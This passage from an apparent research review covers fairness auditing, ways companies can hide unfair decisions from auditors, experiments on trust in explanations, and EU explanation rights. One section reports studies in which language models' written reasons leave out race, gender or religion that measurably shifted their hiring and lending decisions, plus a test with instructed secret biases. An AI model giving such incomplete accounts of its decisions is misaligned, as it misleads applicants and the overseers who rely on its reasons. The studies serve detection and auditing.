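An honest audit can also go out of date. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a model can become if the company changes it afterwards but keeps the same decisions in every case the auditor checked. The auditor can check at most $B$ people in a dataset. In the worst case, the company can increase the gap by at least

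$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}.$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group, and $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. These people are the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group.

The lender refused 50 men and approved 30 women, so $N = 80$ and $s_{\max} = 100$. If the auditor checks 50 people, the company can increase the gap by (80 − 50)/100 = 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50. When the groups are the same size, as here, the formula gives the exact worst case for an auditor who chooses the best people to check.

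This auditor is unrealistically well informed, because all 50 checks have to fall among the 80 people whose decisions the company would want to reverse. A random sample of 50 from the 200 applicants would contain about 20 of those 80, so the company could reverse the other 60 decisions and raise the gap to about 0.80.

The calculation also assumes that the company can change any unchecked decision without affecting the others. This is hard with ordinary models, since a change that affects one applicant usually affects similar applicants too. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases stayed well below the theoretical bound. On COMPAS, logistic regression left the company very little room for any increase once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. But a company could get closer to the worst case by adding a layer of exceptions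 that overrides the model for selected applicants.

The bound builds on a 2024 result, from a team also led by Godinot, that no method of choosing cases beats random sampling if the company's models are flexible enough. Verma and colleagues quantify the damage still possible with a given number of checks, and suggest reducing it through repeated audits and monitoring after deployment.

An auditor can also gain an advantage by keeping some information private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair may get too many of these cases wrong to pass an accuracy check. But if it knows exactly what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that pass both the accuracy check and the fairness check. According to the paper, FRAUD-Detect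 has this weakness because its reference is the company's own model.

Keeping the cases private helps, but often not enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested models that predicted employment from census data and models that recognized features in photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the number of audited cases grew from 100 to 5,000, the difference they could hide fell to zero for a model that recognized smiles, but not for the other three examples.

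Smiles are easy to recognize, so an auditor can expect few honest mistakes and can treat even a modest number of errors as suspicious. Reoffending is much harder to predict. The random forest in the 2019 recidivism experiment was wrong about roughly a third of the suing group. An auditor who has to accept that many honest mistakes will find it hard to pick out the deliberate ones.

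## Readers, deployed systems and the law

### How readers respond

Most people who receive an explanation can't run an auditor's tests, so they can only read it and decide whether to believe it. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied this decision in 47 law students who knew at least a little about bail. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a bail model should use and which it should ignore, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but left out the two facts the students most wanted it to use, earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

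In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either this model's own rules or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. The researchers told them the fidelity of what they were seeing and warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
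|---|---|---|
| The model itself, which uses race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail time and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but 41 people in four groups is about ten each, so the 9.1% and the 10% are probably one person each. Even with groups this small, chance would very rarely produce a difference as large as the one between 9.1% and 88%. The paper's headline figure, that the misleading explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is much less certain, because it would have fallen by about half if one more student had trusted the model after seeing its real rules. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so the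 experiment can't really show that adding the features students wanted made them more trusting.

Nearly all the students who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model, and their reasons mostly concerned those two features. The other students had no way of knowing that the explanation left those features out, and its fidelity of 97% or 98% didn't reveal the omission. This is good evidence that hiding a feature can mislead readers. It isn't evidence of how readers respond to an understated gap in approval rates, because the students judged only lists of rules.

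The remaining six students used an interactive tool that could produce different explanations of the same model. They could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is a very small sample, but the result fits the main experiment, since the tool let students find features that a single explanation could omit. But a company that wanted to hide its use of race would be unlikely to offer a tool that would reveal it.

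A larger experiment partly supports the law-student result. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 200 participants judged an AI system's hiring decisions. They saw a discriminatory explanation, one based on the applicant's experience, or none. Those who saw the discriminatory explanation considered the decisions more unfair than either of the other groups did, and the explanation accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. People's judgements of fairness therefore depend heavily on the reason they read. But the participants had no other information about how the system worked, so the experiment doesn't test whether a false reason can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject.

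### Explanations and audits of deployed systems

Explanations in commercial use can omit important reasons too. Facebook tells users why they saw a particular advertisement. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, found that these explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They appeared to name only the most common attribute the advertiser had selected. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive trait could therefore add a very common attribute, and the explanation would name only that one. This hides the sensitive trait without a surrogate model, much as Bob's truthful advice to Alice hid a feature.

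A case from Austria comes closer to the situation that Aïvodji and colleagues had in mind. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. It said it had reached this score by giving "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts".

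The company gave a customer an account that didn't fit its decision about her, but this isn't a proven case of fairwashing. The judgment doesn't describe a surrogate model or a difference between groups, and the mismatch may have had an innocent cause. The customer could notice it because the account pointed to the opposite result. A fairwashed explanation would be harder to spot, because it would normally agree with the refusal and give a respectable reason for it.

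Auditors face a related problem when a platform controls the interface they use to test it. In their paper on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These don't prove deception, because technical faults can also cause them. In both cases, researchers could detect the discrepancies only because they had a second source to compare.

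The paper proves that an auditor with a single source can't detect a manipulation that passes the fairness test. The test divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's and requires a result of at least 0.8. The lender's real decisions would fail, with 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If the lender answered the auditor with its flattering rules, it would pass, with 0.38/0.42 = 0.90. Asking the same interface more questions wouldn't help, because the lender could answer them all with the same rules.

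The remedy is to compare some of the answers with decisions collected from a source that the platform doesn't control, such as the interface its ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. The public one may show people's names but not their sex, for example, so the auditor has to guess sex from the name and will sometimes be wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore count the mismatches and ask whether there are more than the guessing errors would produce. If the guesses are right with probability $p$ and the platform has falsified a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the expected share of mismatches is

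$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

In their experiment on Adult Income, the guesses were right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons, an honest platform would produce about 7 mismatches and rarely more than 12. A platform that had falsified a tenth of the answers would produce about 19. The experiment detected manipulation 70% of the time using 127 comparisons out of a total of 750 queries.

The auditor must also get the error rate of the guesses from an independent source, such as a census. If the platform persuaded the auditor that 15% of the guesses were wrong, 19 mismatches would look normal.

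Independent data can also help against a flattering surrogate, but the auditor would have to count approvals in a representative set of customers' decision letters rather than look for a letter that contradicts the lender's rules. The lender admits that its rules disagree with its model on 8% of applicants, so one such letter proves nothing.

### Language models' written reasons

If a lender or employer uses a language model to make decisions, the model's written reasons can leave out race or gender even when those features changed the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for white candidates,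 and for women than for men. The decision changed with the signal for 63 résumés, and the model's written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such omissions more systematically. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate language model first read a small sample of the applications and suggested features that might affect the decisions. For each feature, it wrote two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers looked for features that consistently shifted the decisions in one direction, and corrected statistically for the large number of features they tried.

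They also checked the reasons the model gave for the decisions that changed. They reported a feature as a hidden influence only if the model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases, so a "hidden" feature could still be mentioned sometimes. Mentioning a feature only to dismiss it as irrelevant also counted as citing it, which made it harder for a feature to qualify as hidden.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, usually without citing gender, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Five models also favoured women in lending, by about 2 or 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from majority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances,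 it treated the debts as a decisive obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other.

To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular features, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. The main uncertainty is that changing a name or a sentence in an application may change more than the intended feature. The researchers removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason, but some flawed pairs of applications probably remained. Models also varied widely. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%.

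This differs from fairwashing because nobody chose these explanations to deceive. The model produced them along with the decision, and no company searched through alternatives for one that looked fair. They also aren't surrogates, because a paragraph about one applicant can't produce decisions for 200 others. That leaves no gap or fidelity to measure. Like the bail explanation, though, they hide a feature.

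The practical effect may still be similar. An employer that passes the model's reasons on to rejected candidates gives them a plausible explanation that leaves out race or gender, without running anything like LaundryML.

### What EU law requires of an explanation

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues argued that a company could choose a flattering explanation because the law didn't specify what made an explanation valid. The Court of Justice settled part of this question in February 2025, when it ruled in the Austrian case that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online loan application.

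The words "actually applied" make a fairwashed surrogate hard to defend. Its rules describe a procedure that would have approved different people, and the lender chose those rules because they look fair. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that an explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used, so a lender whose model uses gender can't lawfully give a customer an explanation that hides this.

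But the Court also requires the explanation to be concise and easy to understand. It ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Any short explanation of a complicated model has to simplify, and the judgment sets no minimum fidelity, so a company could still present a flattering surrogate as an honest simplification. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. Bob gave Alice this kind of explanation. If he mentions only her income and years of work, he may breach the duty to reveal which data the model used, but she would need other evidence to find out.

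The ruling offers even less protection against an explanation that understates the gap between a lender's approval rates for men and women. It concerns one person's right to understand one decision, and a customer can receive an accurate explanation of her own refusal without learning either rate.

An official can get enough information to expose a false explanation, but a customer and any expert she hires may not. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to the woman, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. If it also gave each person's sex, such a list could reveal a gap between men's and women's scores. The Court of Justice didn't give her a right to all of this. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand it to the data protection authority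 or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR also lets the authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its work.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers harmful decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, even if a person makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides this right, so it probably adds most for decisions that aren't fully automated.

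It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't postpone Article 86, which therefore applies on its face from 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so a lender could reasonably argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

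Article 86 doesn't close the gap that the 2019 paper described. It doesn't define how accurate an explanation must be, and it gives the applicant no access to the model or to other people's decisions.

Article 77 is more useful for checking because it lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documentation on a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the regulator to organize technical tests. These tests could reveal a hidden feature or an understated gap.

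These powers belong to public bodies, so a university researcher or a group of rejected applicants would have to persuade one of them to act. The powers also depend on the same high-risk classification as Article 86 and may have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, the regulator would need to check the test results against decisions made about real customers.
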